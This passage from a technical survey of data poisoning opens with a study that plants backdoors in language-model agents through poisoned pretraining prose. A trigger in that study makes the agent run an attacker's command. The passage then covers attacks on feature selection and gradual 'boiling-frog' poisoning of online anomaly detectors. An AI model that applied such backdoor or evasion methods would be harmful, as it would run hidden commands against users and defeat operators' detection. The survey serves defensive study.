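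The poison for some models was mock conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. For others, it was ordinary prose that presents the link between trigger and command as a fact. The prose worked far better. With the more effective trigger, the success rate in the largest model was 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training replaces a learned response more easily than a learned belief because that training never corrects the belief.

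They compared a rare string, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, with ordinary text that already occurs on the victim's computer. These are the results for prose after all the training:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

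The percentages count a test prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that did so in only 8% of attempts could reach 92.7% on this measure. Hu and colleagues reasonably argue that an attacker needs only one success among many users, but the risk to one user on a single request may be much lower. The trigger itself may not explain the whole difference between the two results, because the test prompts also differed. The ordinary text was part of the user's own request, while the rare string was in material attached to an unrelated task.

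Standard tests would have missed the backdoor, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and almost never produced the command without the trigger. Even with the trigger, they rarely produced the command straight after pretraining, because they hadn't yet learned the conversation format. The backdoor emerged when they learned that format through fine-tuning on clean data.

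In this experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. Graf and colleagues' estimate implies that an attacker needs about 25 comments to get one document into a corpus, so poisoning at this rate would take more than 12 million comments. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare string and the largest model. The agent produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents and on 0.8% with 50,000. They trained only one model at each of these rates and attribute the higher result with less poison to chance. Making an agent run a command therefore seems to take much more poison than making a model produce gibberish, although the gibberish experiment measured success before any later training.

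All three models saw the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. The larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe in commercial models, which are far larger, but they couldn't afford to test this. Many developers add a stage of training on high-quality text after pretraining, and its effect on such a backdoor is unknown.

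## Poisoning feature selection

Poison samples can also change which input features a model uses. Many datasets have far more features than a model needs, so developers often keep only the most informative ones, which reduces the computation needed for training and makes the model easier to understand. If poison makes the selection step drop a useful feature, the finished model can't use the information in it.

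Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, describe a spammer who wants a spam filter to leave out certain words that often appear in her spam. People also treat the selected features as findings. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, imagine a drug company that poisons patient data so that an irrelevant factor seems to contribute to a disease, which helps it advertise a medicine. The company doesn't care whether the model's predictions get worse.

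### How a penalty selects features

Some selection methods, called wrappers, train a model on many subsets of the features and keep the best subset. Filters score the features before training starts. Embedded methods select features during training, and researchers have studied poisoning mostly on three of these: LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net. All three fit a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ by minimising

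$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The first part is the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large weights, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. In LASSO, the penalty $\Omega(w)$ is the sum of the absolute weights, $\sum_j |w_j|$. In ridge regression, it is half the sum of their squares, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$. The elastic net mixes the two in proportions $\rho$ and $1 - \rho$. Ideally, the penalty would count the features in use, but solving the problem with that penalty is NP-hard, and LASSO is a manageable substitute.

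The absolute value is what lets a penalty remove a feature completely. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero and unit variance, and let $c$ be the average product of one feature and the label. When the feature's weight is zero, the data push it away from zero with strength $|c|$. LASSO's penalty pushes back with strength $\lambda$ however small the weight is, so the weight stays at zero unless $|c|$ exceeds $\lambda$. Ridge regression pushes back with strength $\lambda |w|$, which vanishes at zero, so even a tiny correlation gives the feature some weight. The resulting weights are

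$$w_{\text{LASSO}} = \operatorname{sign}(c)\max(|c| - \lambda,\, 0), \qquad w_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{c}{1 + \lambda}$$

The elastic net also has a cut-off, but at $\rho\lambda$, so it keeps more features than LASSO at the same $\lambda$. Ridge regression keeps every feature, so a developer who wants a shorter list has to take the ones with the largest weights.

### Two features and five poison samples

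Suppose a training set has 100 samples and two uncorrelated features, A and B. The features and the label all have mean zero and unit variance, and for simplicity the model has no constant term $b$. A's correlation with the label is 0.30, and B's is 0.20. With a penalty of 0.25, LASSO gives A a weight of 0.05 and B a weight of zero, so it selects only A.

An attacker now adds five samples, each with A = -2, B = 2 and a label of 2. The average products become

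$$c_A = \frac{30 - 5 \times 4}{105} \approx 0.10, \qquad c_B = \frac{20 + 5 \times 4}{105} \approx 0.38$$

LASSO now selects only B. The poison also makes A and B slightly correlated, but not enough to change the outcome. None of the values is extreme, since about one in twenty values from a bell curve lies two or more standard deviations from the mean.

If the developer limits every value to the range from -1 to 1, the most damaging sample the attacker can add has A = -1, B = 1 and a label of 1. Five such samples lower $c_A$ to 0.24 and raise $c_B$ to 0.24, both just under the penalty, so LASSO selects neither feature. The attacker would need seven samples to make LASSO select B.

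The next table shows how the original five poison samples affect each method at the same penalty, with $\rho = 0.5$ for the elastic net. The error is the mean squared error on the 100 clean samples. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Method | Weights of A and B before | Weights of A and B after | Clean error before | Clean error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.05 and 0 | 0 and 0.11 | 0.973 | 0.967 |
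| Elastic net | 0.16 and 0.07 | 0.01 and 0.20 | 0.909 | 0.956 |
| Ridge | 0.24 and 0.16 | 0.11 and 0.29 | 0.875 | 0.915 |

LASSO now selects completely different features, yet its predictions are slightly better than before the attack. The penalty had already shrunk A's weight so much that the model had little accuracy to lose. Ridge regression keeps both features but loses accuracy. A test of accuracy alone would miss the attack on LASSO, so the stability of the selected set needs to be measured separately.

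### Malware in PDF files

Xiao and colleagues ran the first systematic test of poisoning against these three methods. Their attacker wants to raise the classification error and has $m$ clean samples, either the victim's own training data or similar data from the same source. The attacker looks for the poison sample that maximises

$$W = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f(\hat{x}_j) - \hat{y}_j\right)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

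where $f$ and $w$ come from training on those samples plus the poison. This is the bilevel problem again, with the victim's own training objective as the attacker's measure of damage. It contains no term for which features the victim selects, so any change in the selection is a by-product.

As in the attack on support vector machines, the attacker improves each poison sample by following a gradient. With LASSO this is awkward because the absolute value has a kink at zero and therefore no single slope there. Xiao and colleagues get around this by using the condition that holds at the end of training:

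$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)x_i + \lambda\, r = 0$$

Here $r$ is the slope of the penalty. For LASSO, each entry of $r$ is 1 if the corresponding weight is positive, -1 if it is negative, and a value from -1 to 1 if it is zero. After training, the attacker knows everything in the equation except the entries of $r$ for the zero weights, and so can solve for them. The rest of the calculation is the same as for support vector machines.

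The researchers tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. A PDF describes its contents with keywords, and each feature was the number of times one of 114 keywords occurred. They collected 5,993 malicious files and 5,951 harmless ones, then drew five training sets of 300 files and five test sets of 5,000. They capped each count at 20 to limit what the attacker could change, then divided it by 20.

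Without poison, LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net all had very small errors, about 2% for LASSO. When poison made up 20% of the training data (75 files added to 300), LASSO's error rose to 20%, and the errors of the other two rose slightly less. Adding copies of random files with flipped labels raised the errors much less.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers took the $k$ features with the largest weights before and after poisoning and calculated Kuncheva's stability index. If the two sets share $r$ of their $k$ features, out of $d$ in total, the index is

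$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d - k)}$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for sets that overlap only by chance. With 114 keywords and $k = 30$, two random sets share about eight keywords, while two sets with an index of 0.5 share 19. The index for LASSO fell to almost zero with less than 5% poison, or at most 15 files, so its 30 highest-ranked keywords overlapped with the original 30 about as much as a random draw would. The elastic net was similarly unstable, and ridge regression was more stable.

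This may be partly because ridge regression spreads its weights more evenly over more features, which reduces the influence of any one sample. Xiao and colleagues point out that LASSO's reputation for robustness applies to random errors in the data. Unlike random errors, which push a weight up as often as down, poison samples can all push it in the same direction.

They conclude that the attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection", which goes further than the evidence. An index near zero shows that the poison scrambled the selection. To show control, an attacker would have to choose some features in advance and get the victim to select them. The researchers outline such an attack, which would force the selection of features that are easy to fake later, but didn't test it.

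LASSO also still classified about 80% of files correctly at the highest poisoning rate, although its selection had become almost random at much lower rates. Many keywords probably carry overlapping information, so quite different sets can work nearly as well. The almost random selection may matter less to a developer who only wants to catch malware, but it would badly mislead an analyst who reads the list to learn what distinguishes malicious files.

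The experiment does not show whether an attacker could build working PDF files with the chosen keyword counts and get antivirus programs to assign them the intended labels.

### Whether the penalty stays fixed

The attack treats the penalty strength $\lambda$ as a constant, although a developer can retune it after the data change. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that fixing $\lambda$ makes Xiao and colleagues' results too pessimistic. They let the victim choose $\lambda$ by testing on a small set of trusted samples. The attacker knows this set and everything else about the victim, and optimises the poison against the same procedure.

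Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested logistic regression and deep networks on several datasets, including standard image collections. The chosen penalty strength $\lambda$ rose as the amount of poison increased, and the stronger penalty reduced the damage. A fixed $\lambda$ did worse, because a high value lowers accuracy when there is no attack and a low value leaves the model vulnerable. They also report that the penalty made feature selection more stable.

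The trusted samples are essential because cross-validation, which developers often use to choose $\lambda$, provides no clean test data when the training data are poisoned. It repeatedly splits the training data into a part for training and a part for testing, so the test parts contain poison too.

A stronger penalty also can't undo every change the poison makes. In the two-feature example, raising $\lambda$ to 0.40 keeps the poisoned feature B out, but A stays out too. No value of $\lambda$ makes LASSO select A alone, because the poison has reversed the order of the two features.

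### How much it helps to see the data

In the PDF experiment, an attacker with similar data did about as well as one with the victim's own training set, but Deng and colleagues prove that this isn't true in general. They compare two attackers who both know the learning algorithm and the exact probability distribution of the data. The "data-aware" attacker also sees the victim's samples before choosing the poison, while the "data-oblivious" attacker doesn't. Each adds $k$ samples of limited size and wins if the poison changes the set of features LASSO selects.

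The theorem is that for any $k$ and any two probabilities $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$, there is a problem that LASSO normally solves correctly, in which every data-oblivious attacker wins with probability at most $\varepsilon_1$, while some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least $\varepsilon_2$. For example, $\varepsilon_1$ could be 1% and $\varepsilon_2$ could be 99%.

The proof depends on chance correlations. In a sample of 300, an irrelevant feature typically has a correlation of about 0.06 with the label by chance, but among 500,000 irrelevant features, the largest such correlation will be around 0.28. That feature may lie so close to LASSO's cut-off that a few poison samples push it over. Deng and colleagues call such a feature "unstable". A data-aware attacker can look for it, but a data-oblivious attacker has to guess, because every irrelevant feature is equally likely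 to be the unstable one and the size limit prevents the attacker from pushing many features at once.

Suppose each irrelevant feature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unstable. With 500,000 of them, more than 99% of datasets have at least one unstable feature, but a guess at any particular feature is right only once in 100,000 attempts. Adding more irrelevant features widens this gap as much as the theorem requires.

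In their experiments, Deng and colleagues give every poison sample a value of 1 for the chosen feature, 0 for all other features, and a label of 1. With their scaling of the penalty, LASSO selects a feature once the sum, over all samples, of the feature's value times the unexplained part of the label exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value. Each poison sample adds 1 to that sum. One of their datasets has 187 smokers, some with lung cancer, and 19,993 genes as features, with $\lambda = 9.35$. By this arithmetic, a gene needs ten poison samples if its sum starts at zero and one if it starts at 8.5.

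Both attackers use the same kind of poison, so all the advantage comes from choosing the right feature. Deng and colleagues varied how much of the data the attacker could see, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and counted the poison samples needed. On artificial data with 300 samples and 500,000 features, the attacker who saw nothing needed far more than the one who saw everything. Results were similar on the lung cancer data and another genetic dataset, where even an attacker who saw half of the data couldn't identify the most unstable gene. With handwritten digits, seeing a smaller share of the data was enough to help, which they attribute to the data being less noisy.

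The PDF detectors had only 114 features for 300 samples, so there were far fewer chance correlations to exploit. Xiao and colleagues' attacker also aimed to raise the error, which probably depends on keywords that matter in any sample from the same source. The two results are therefore compatible. Keeping training data secret should help most where features greatly outnumber samples, as in genetics. But the attacker in the theorem succeeds by adding a single irrelevant feature to the model, and that feature might get a tiny weight and hardly affect predictions.

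### Choosing which features to change

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, give the attacker control over particular features. The attacker sees the whole dataset and can edit any value in it, within a limit on the total size of the changes. Some weights should shrink (set $S$), some should grow (set $E$) and the rest should stay as they were (set $U$), so that the change attracts less attention. The attacker minimises

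$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{i \in S} s_i \hat{w}_i^2 \;-\; \sum_{i \in E} e_i \hat{w}_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \in U} \mu_i\left(\hat{w}_i - w_i\right)^2\right]$$

where $w_i$ is the original weight, $\hat{w}_i$ is the weight after the attack, and $s_i$, $e_i$ and $\mu_i$ are positive numbers that set the priorities. To deal with the kink at zero, Li and colleagues replace LASSO's penalty with a smooth approximation that comes closer and closer to it. This gives them a usable gradient even for weights that LASSO had set to zero.

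One test of the attack used 60 samples of petrol, with light measurements at 401 wavelengths to predict the octane rating. Before the attack, LASSO chose a few wavelengths and explained 97.9% of the variation in the test samples. The attacker aimed to suppress two wavelengths, leave two others unchanged and promote any of the rest. After the attack, two wavelengths that previously had zero weight became prominent, and the model explained only 69.4% of the variation.

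Another experiment used a version of LASSO that selects groups of features to predict the temperature in Brazil from six monthly measurements at each of 403 places in the ocean. Before the attack, the most important place was just off the Brazilian coast. Li and colleagues suppressed it and promoted a different one by changing each training value by at most 0.2. The share of temperature variation that the model explained fell from 55% to 37%, and anyone who used the model to study the climate would have looked at the wrong part of the ocean.

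They also falsified the signals that 30 sensors received from four sources, so that one real source disappeared and a false one appeared in another direction. They consider this hard to detect because the altered signals look like ordinary noise. But they allowed changes of up to 1.5 in each measurement, while the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1, so an operator who knew the usual noise level might well notice.

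These experiments demonstrate the control that was missing from the PDF study, but their attacker is much more powerful because it can edit every value instead of only adding samples. A limit on the total change also cannot be converted into a poisoning rate.

### Filters and other selection methods

Filters don't train a model, so the attacker has no trained weights to differentiate. Many of them rank features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label:

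$$I(F; Y) = H(F) + H(Y) - H(F, Y)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. The popular filter mRMR first selects the feature with the highest mutual information with the label. It then adds features one at a time, scoring each by its mutual information with the label minus its average mutual information with the features already selected. The subtraction is meant to avoid near-duplicates.

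Liu and Ditzler (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR*, wrote that nobody had yet designed a poisoning attack for this family of filters. In *Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection*, Liu and Ditzler (2021) extended their work to seven such filters. Their attack makes the filter choose a "fake best" feature first instead of the real best one. The filter scores each later candidate against the features already chosen, so a wrong first choice can change the rest of the list. The attacker calculates values only for the two features and the label, and copies the rest of the poison sample from a random clean sample to make it less conspicuous.

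On 16 standard datasets, the attack changed the selections of all seven filters, but by very different amounts. Less informative fake features took more poison to promote. Liu and Ditzler allowed up to one poison sample per honest sample, a poisoning rate of 50%, but some features still couldn't reach first place. Promoting the second-best feature is much easier, but presumably does less harm.

The attack exploits the way these filters choose features in sequence. A simpler filter called MIM takes the $k$ features with the highest mutual information, so swapping its first and second choices would leave the selected set unchanged. MIM may still be vulnerable to other attacks. In *Attack Transferability Against Information-Theoretic Feature Selection*, Gupta, Golota and Ditzler examined gradient-based poison against MIM, mRMR and a related filter, and report that it can make such filters' selections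 much less stable on five datasets.

According to Liu and Ditzler, experiments showed that the poison from Xiao and colleagues' earlier attack on LASSO is easy to detect. Frederickson and colleagues later added a term to the attacker's objective that keeps poison samples close to honest ones. This restricts the attacker much as the limit on values does in the two-feature example.

Some selection methods aim for stability by running LASSO on many random resamples of the data and keeping the features it selects consistently. This protects against accidents of sampling, but most resamples of a poisoned dataset also contain poison. *Robusta* (2021) reports that such a method selected a consistent set of features, but the resulting model was still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Those attacks altered the model's inputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about poisoning. *Adversarial LassoNet*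 (2026), which removes unstable features during training, also defines stability in terms of small changes to a sample's inputs and doesn't consider inserted samples.

There has been little research on poisoning feature selection since 2015, and most of it concerns LASSO or filters based on mutual information. Wrappers have received less attention, and the experiments all use fixed datasets that the researchers poisoned themselves. No one appears to have published a test on a working pipeline, where a developer might select features once and keep the same list through many rounds of retraining. Poison added before the selection could then keep a useful feature out of every later model, though any added afterward would not change the list.

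## Shifting an online anomaly detector gradually

Most poisoning experiments alter a dataset once and then train one model on it. But anomaly detectors usually have to keep learning after deployment, because normal behaviour gradually changes, which researchers call concept drift. People install new programs or work different hours, and a detector trained on last year's traffic raises more and more false alarms. The usual remedy is to retrain the deployed detector repeatedly on newly collected data, which is called online training.

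Operators don't have time to check all the training data by hand, so they tend to rely on the detector's own output. Data that raises no alert counts as normal and goes into the next round of training. An attacker can therefore send slightly unusual data that the detector still accepts. After training on it, the detector accepts slightly more unusual data, which the attacker sends next. This can continue until the detector accepts the attack it was supposed to catch. If every step is too small to raise an alert, this is called a boiling-frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog can be boiled by heating the water slowly.

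### One centre and a fixed radius

The simplest online anomaly detector stores the mean of its training points and flags any new point more than a distance $r$ from it. For web traffic, a point might be a list of how often each short sequence of bytes occurs in a request. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker can move the mean. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) specify that the detector updates its mean only with points it accepts and that $r$ never changes. Operators usually set $r$ by hand after looking at false alarms, and learning it from the data would give the attacker something else to poison.

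The attacker wants the detector to accept an attack point outside the radius. They know the detector and its training data, and can add new points but can't change old ones. Kloft and Laskov consider this knowledge realistic because anyone who can watch the same traffic can calculate roughly the same mean. The best poison point lies on the straight line from the current mean to the attack point, at distance $r$ from the mean. A closer point would move the mean less, and the detector would reject one further away.

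Suppose the detector starts with $n$ points and keeps everything it accepts. The first poison point moves the mean by $r/(n+1)$, the second by $r/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ poison points, the shift measured in radii is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \;\le\; \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

To reach a shift $D$, the attacker needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ points. With $n = 1{,}000$, a shift of $5r$ ($D = 5$) takes about 147,000 points. Kloft and Laskov credit Nelson and Joseph with finding this exponential growth in 2006.

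The same protection makes the mean just as slow to follow legitimate changes in the data. Once the detector has stored 100,000 points, the next one has a weight of about 1 in 100,000. If normal traffic changes, the detector will raise false alarms for a very long time, which defeats the purpose of retraining it.

### Which old point to drop

A detector that keeps only $n$ points has to drop one whenever it adds one. The easiest method is to subtract the current mean instead of an actual point, because then the detector doesn't have to store any points. Every poison point now moves the mean by $r/n$, however many came before, so with $n = 1{,}000$, a shift of $5r$ takes 5,000 points. Dropping a random point has the same effect on average.

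Dropping the oldest point helps the attacker further. At first, each poison point replaces an honest one from near the original mean, so the mean moves by $r/n$ plus $1/n$ of the distance it has already covered. Once new poison is replacing old poison, the stored points form an evenly spaced line with the mean in the middle. The newest point lies $r$ ahead of the mean, so the line is about $2r$ long and the mean moves by about $2r/n$ per point. Kloft and Laskov call dropping the oldest point essentially equivalent to subtracting the mean, but their update formula implies that it lets an attacker shift the mean by $5r$ with only about half as many points.

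The table gives the approximate number of poison points needed when $n = 1{,}000$ and the attacker supplies all the new data:

| What the detector drops | Shift of $0.18r$ | Shift of $r$ | Shift of $5r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 1,700 | 147,000 |
| A random point, or the mean | 180 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| The oldest point | 170 | 690 | 2,700 |

The first column is probably the most relevant to real attacks, because all the web exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested lay within about $0.18r$ of the accepted region. At that distance, keeping all the data hardly helps.

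Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point closest to the new one, which should preserve variety in the training data. The mean then moves by only $1/n$ of the gap between the two points. They expected this to make the attack harder, and it does with few features, but with many features even the closest points lie far apart. They estimate the gap as roughly $r\,n^{-1/d}$ for $d$ features. With 100 stored points, that is 10% of $r$ for two features and 95% for a hundred. In simulations with 100 stored points and 500 poison points, the shift grew steadily for every number of features. With two features, the rule was about as safe as keeping everything, but with a hundred it was less safe than subtracting the mean.

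### When honest data keeps arriving

An attacker rarely supplies all the new data. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability $v$ and is otherwise an honest point drawn from around the original mean. If the detector subtracts the mean, the expected change in the shift per new point is

$$\Delta D = \frac{1}{n}\left(v - (1 - v)D\right)$$

The first term is the attacker's push. The second is the pull of the honest points, which grows as the mean moves away from them. The shift stops growing when the two are equal, at

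$$D = \frac{v}{1 - v}$$

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by only about $0.053r$ on average, however long the attack lasts. With $n = 1{,}000$, the shift reaches 95% of that limit after about 3,200 new points, of which about 160 are poison.

The limit doesn't depend on $n$, so a longer memory only delays the attack. By the same arithmetic, a detector that starts with 1,000 points and never drops any would approach the same limit. It would take about 22,000 new points to get 95% of the way there. For a detector with a steady supply of honest data, the attacker's share of the traffic matters much more than the total number of poison points.

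The formula assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In reality, moving the accepted region leaves some honest points outside it. They raise false alarms and drop out of training, which weakens their pull. At a shift of more than $2r$, the detector would reject all honest traffic and nothing would oppose the attacker. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a detector whose operator watches the false-alarm rate. If it exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator restores a safe earlier version and stops the updates for a while. The expected shift is then at most

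$$\frac{v + \alpha(1 - v)}{(1 - v)(1 - \alpha)}$$

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, this is $0.058r$ if the operator tolerates 0.5% false alarms and $0.17r$ if the operator tolerates 10%. The guarantee is only useful if somebody reliably measures false alarms, which requires knowing which alarms are false. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov measured them on a separate set of clean requests.

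The attacker's share also has to stay constant. A website may receive thousands of requests an hour during the day and almost none at night. If the detector updates after every request, an attacker could send 180 poison requests during a quiet hour and shift the mean by nearly $0.18r$ before honest traffic returns, even if those requests are a tiny share of the day's total. Collecting a day's data before each update, which Kloft and Laskov suggest for measuring the false-alarm rate, would probably help too if the detector then trained on that data in random order.

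A harder problem is that the model assumes honest points always come from the same distribution, which leaves out concept drift, the reason for retraining. If normal traffic drifts towards the attack point, the attacker needs correspondingly less poison, and the operator will find it harder to tell whether drift or poison is shifting the detector.

### Web exploits as a test

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 kinds that they generated with a security-testing toolkit. In the first experiment, the attacker supplied all the new data to a detector that stored 250 requests and dropped the one closest to each new request. The attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the stored requests, or about 88, before the detector accepted the exploit. The mean of the stored requests moved about half as fast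 as it would have if the detector had subtracted the mean instead of dropping the closest request.

Kloft and Laskov then used the formula to calculate what share of the traffic an attacker would need for each kind of exploit. The exploits lay between $0.058r$ and $0.179r$ outside the accepted region, which corresponds to shares of 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov checked only the 15.2% prediction by simulating the whole attack, which failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

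As with spam, the number of poison requests that make up a given share depends on how much honest traffic there is. The same share is 58 to 179 poison requests a day on a server that gets 1,000 honest requests, but 58,000 to 179,000 on a website that gets a million.

The attacker also has to turn each calculated point into a real request. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* criticised earlier work, including Kloft and Laskov's, for constructing attack points in the nonlinear case only as numbers inside the model, which an attacker can't send. Kloft and Laskov used a linear version for most of their experiments and approximated the points by joining pieces of ordinary requests. They admit that this makes the requests much longer and therefore conspicuous, and they blame the approximations for the slower progress in the first experiment.

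### Backbone traffic and principal components

A detector can also relearn the shape of normal behaviour, and then an attacker can change more than its centre. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data varies most. On a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities, the volumes on different links rise and fall together, so a few directions describe most of the normal variation. The detector projects each new measurement onto those directions and subtracts the result. What remains is the residual. If $y$ lists the traffic on all links, $\mu$ is its mean and the columns of $V$ are the chosen directions, the detector raises an alert when

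$$\left\|(I - VV^\top)(y - \mu)\right\|^2 > Q$$

where $Q$ is the detection threshold. In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to send a flood of traffic across such a network to knock a victim offline. In the weeks before the flood, the attacker sends extra traffic, which they call chaff, along the same route. The chaff varies a lot, so training treats variation along that route as normal.

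For example, suppose a network has two independent links, A and B, whose traffic has standard deviations of 3 and 1, and the detector keeps one direction. It keeps A, because A's variance is 9 and B's is 1, so a flood on B is all residual and raises an alert. The attacker then adds 6 units of traffic to B in a random half of the time intervals. This raises B's variance by 9, to 10, so the detector keeps B instead. A flood on B now leaves no residual. Ordinary changes on A now leave a residual, so the detector may also raise more false alarms.

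Random chaff requires no knowledge of the network. An attacker who can see the current traffic on the link can do better by adding chaff only when traffic is already above average, and adding more the further above average it is. The variance of the total is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y + c) = \operatorname{Var}(y) + \operatorname{Var}(c) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(y, c)$$

where $y$ is now the traffic on that one link and $c$ is the chaff. Random chaff has no covariance with the existing traffic, but chaff that follows the peaks does, so the same amount of it has more effect. Rubinstein and colleagues also studied an attacker who can see and add traffic on every link and knows the future. They call these abilities unrealistic and used them to find the limits of the attack.

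The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything that raised an alert. This creates the same feedback loop as in the centroid detector. If the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week, each new model is trained on the previous week's chaff and is less likely to reject the next week's.

The researchers used traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites, measured every five minutes. An earlier summary, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, gives these rates for missed floods:

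| Chaff before the flood | Missed floods |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One week, 4% more traffic on the route | 8% |
| One week, 10% more traffic on the route | 24% |
| Three weeks, growing by 5% a week | 50% |

If the weekly increases compound, traffic on the route is about 16% above normal by the third week, though the operator sees only a modest change from one week to the next. The percentages refer to the links along one route, so the attacker's share of all network traffic is smaller. Using more directions did not protect the detector.

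The centroid limit doesn't apply here because its derivation assumes a fixed radius and a constant share of poison. This detector relearns its directions and threshold each week, and the gradual attacker keeps increasing the amount of chaff.

### A detector based on medians

The defence in *ANTIDOTE* replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the measurements from their own median. Variance squares each distance, so a few extreme values can dominate it. Suppose the attacker in the two-link example adds 10 units to B in a tenth of the intervals instead of 6 units in half of them. B's variance again rises to 10, and ordinary PCA switches to B. B's median absolute deviation stays below 0.8, while A's is about 2 if A's traffic follows a bell curve. The median-based method therefore keeps A.

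An attacker who can add traffic for much of the week can still influence a median-based detector, at least in such a simple network. If the attacker adds 6 units in half of the intervals, B's median absolute deviation rises to about 3, and the method switches to B.

Rubinstein and colleagues also changed the detection threshold. The original formula assumes that residuals follow a bell curve, but they found more extreme residuals than a bell curve predicts, so they used a distribution with longer tails. In their tests on Abilene, moderate amounts of chaff brought the ordinary detector close to random guessing. The new detector missed far fewer floods after poisoning, rejected more of the chaff during training and protected nearly every route. Without poisoning, it performed about as well as the original. This is good evidence that the new detector resists the kinds of chaff they tried, though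 all of it comes from one network. They limited most of the attacks to a single entry point, and their attacker couldn't remove existing traffic or falsify the measurements.

### Timing in other online learners

The order of the data hardly matters when a developer trains on a fixed dataset, but it can matter a lot in online training. Suppose an attacker has 100 poison points for a centroid detector that stores the equivalent of 1,000 points and subtracts the current mean each time a new point arrives. The poison points shift the mean by $0.1r$ if the attacker sends them just before the attack. If 1,000 honest points arrive in between, only about 37% of the shift remains. An attacker who needs the detector to fail at one moment therefore does better to send the poison late, while one who benefits from every error may do better to start early.

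Wang and Chaudhuri separate these two goals in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018). In their "semi-online" setting, only the model at the end of the data stream matters, while in the "fully-online" setting the attacker also benefits from errors the model makes during the stream. According to the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), they formulate the problem for a linear classifier and a white-box attacker who can modify part of the stream. Their attacks did much better than an attack that ignored the order of the data. Wang and Chaudhuri left neural networks and defences for online learning to later work.

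A real attacker usually doesn't know which honest data will arrive next. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), Zhang, Zhu and Lessard study an attacker who sees each training example as it arrives and may alter it, but knows neither the later examples nor the distribution they come from. They treat this as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the model's state by altering examples. One of their methods, model predictive control, plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. The other uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which changes help the attack. Both methods produced nearly optimal attacks in their experiments. They also prove a limit on how much worse the attacker does by not knowing the distribution.

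Kloft and Laskov show that taking the largest possible step each time is the attacker's best overall strategy against a centroid detector that keeps every point or subtracts the mean, so planning ahead brings no benefit. They couldn't show this for the detector that drops the closest point, because each step changes which points the attacker can replace later.

Other anomaly detectors have no single centre for an attacker to move. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a thesis from Purdue University, estimates how many poison samples an attacker would need against three of them. DBSCAN groups points that lie close together, LOF compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, and a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data. The thesis compares its estimates with the number of samples needed to hide real anomalies in standard test datasets.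 Such estimates could help an operator choose a detector. With DBSCAN, an attacker can presumably lay a trail of closely spaced points from the normal data to the attack, so an attack farther from the normal data needs more poison samples.

### Intrusion detectors that update themselves

Interest in online training has grown since these studies because intrusion detectors quickly become outdated. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes this drift as permanent and partly adversarial. Attackers change their tactics because security teams are tracking them, and legitimate network behaviour changes too. An operator therefore can't just freeze the detector to avoid poisoning, because it would then miss new attacks and raise false alarms about new software.

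*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to keep a detector up to date. Some systems periodically retrain from scratch on a recent window of data, and others adjust the existing weights a little at a time. Ensembles combine older and newer classifiers. Continual learning methods are designed to add new knowledge without losing the old, and self-supervised methods generate labels for new data when human labels are scarce.

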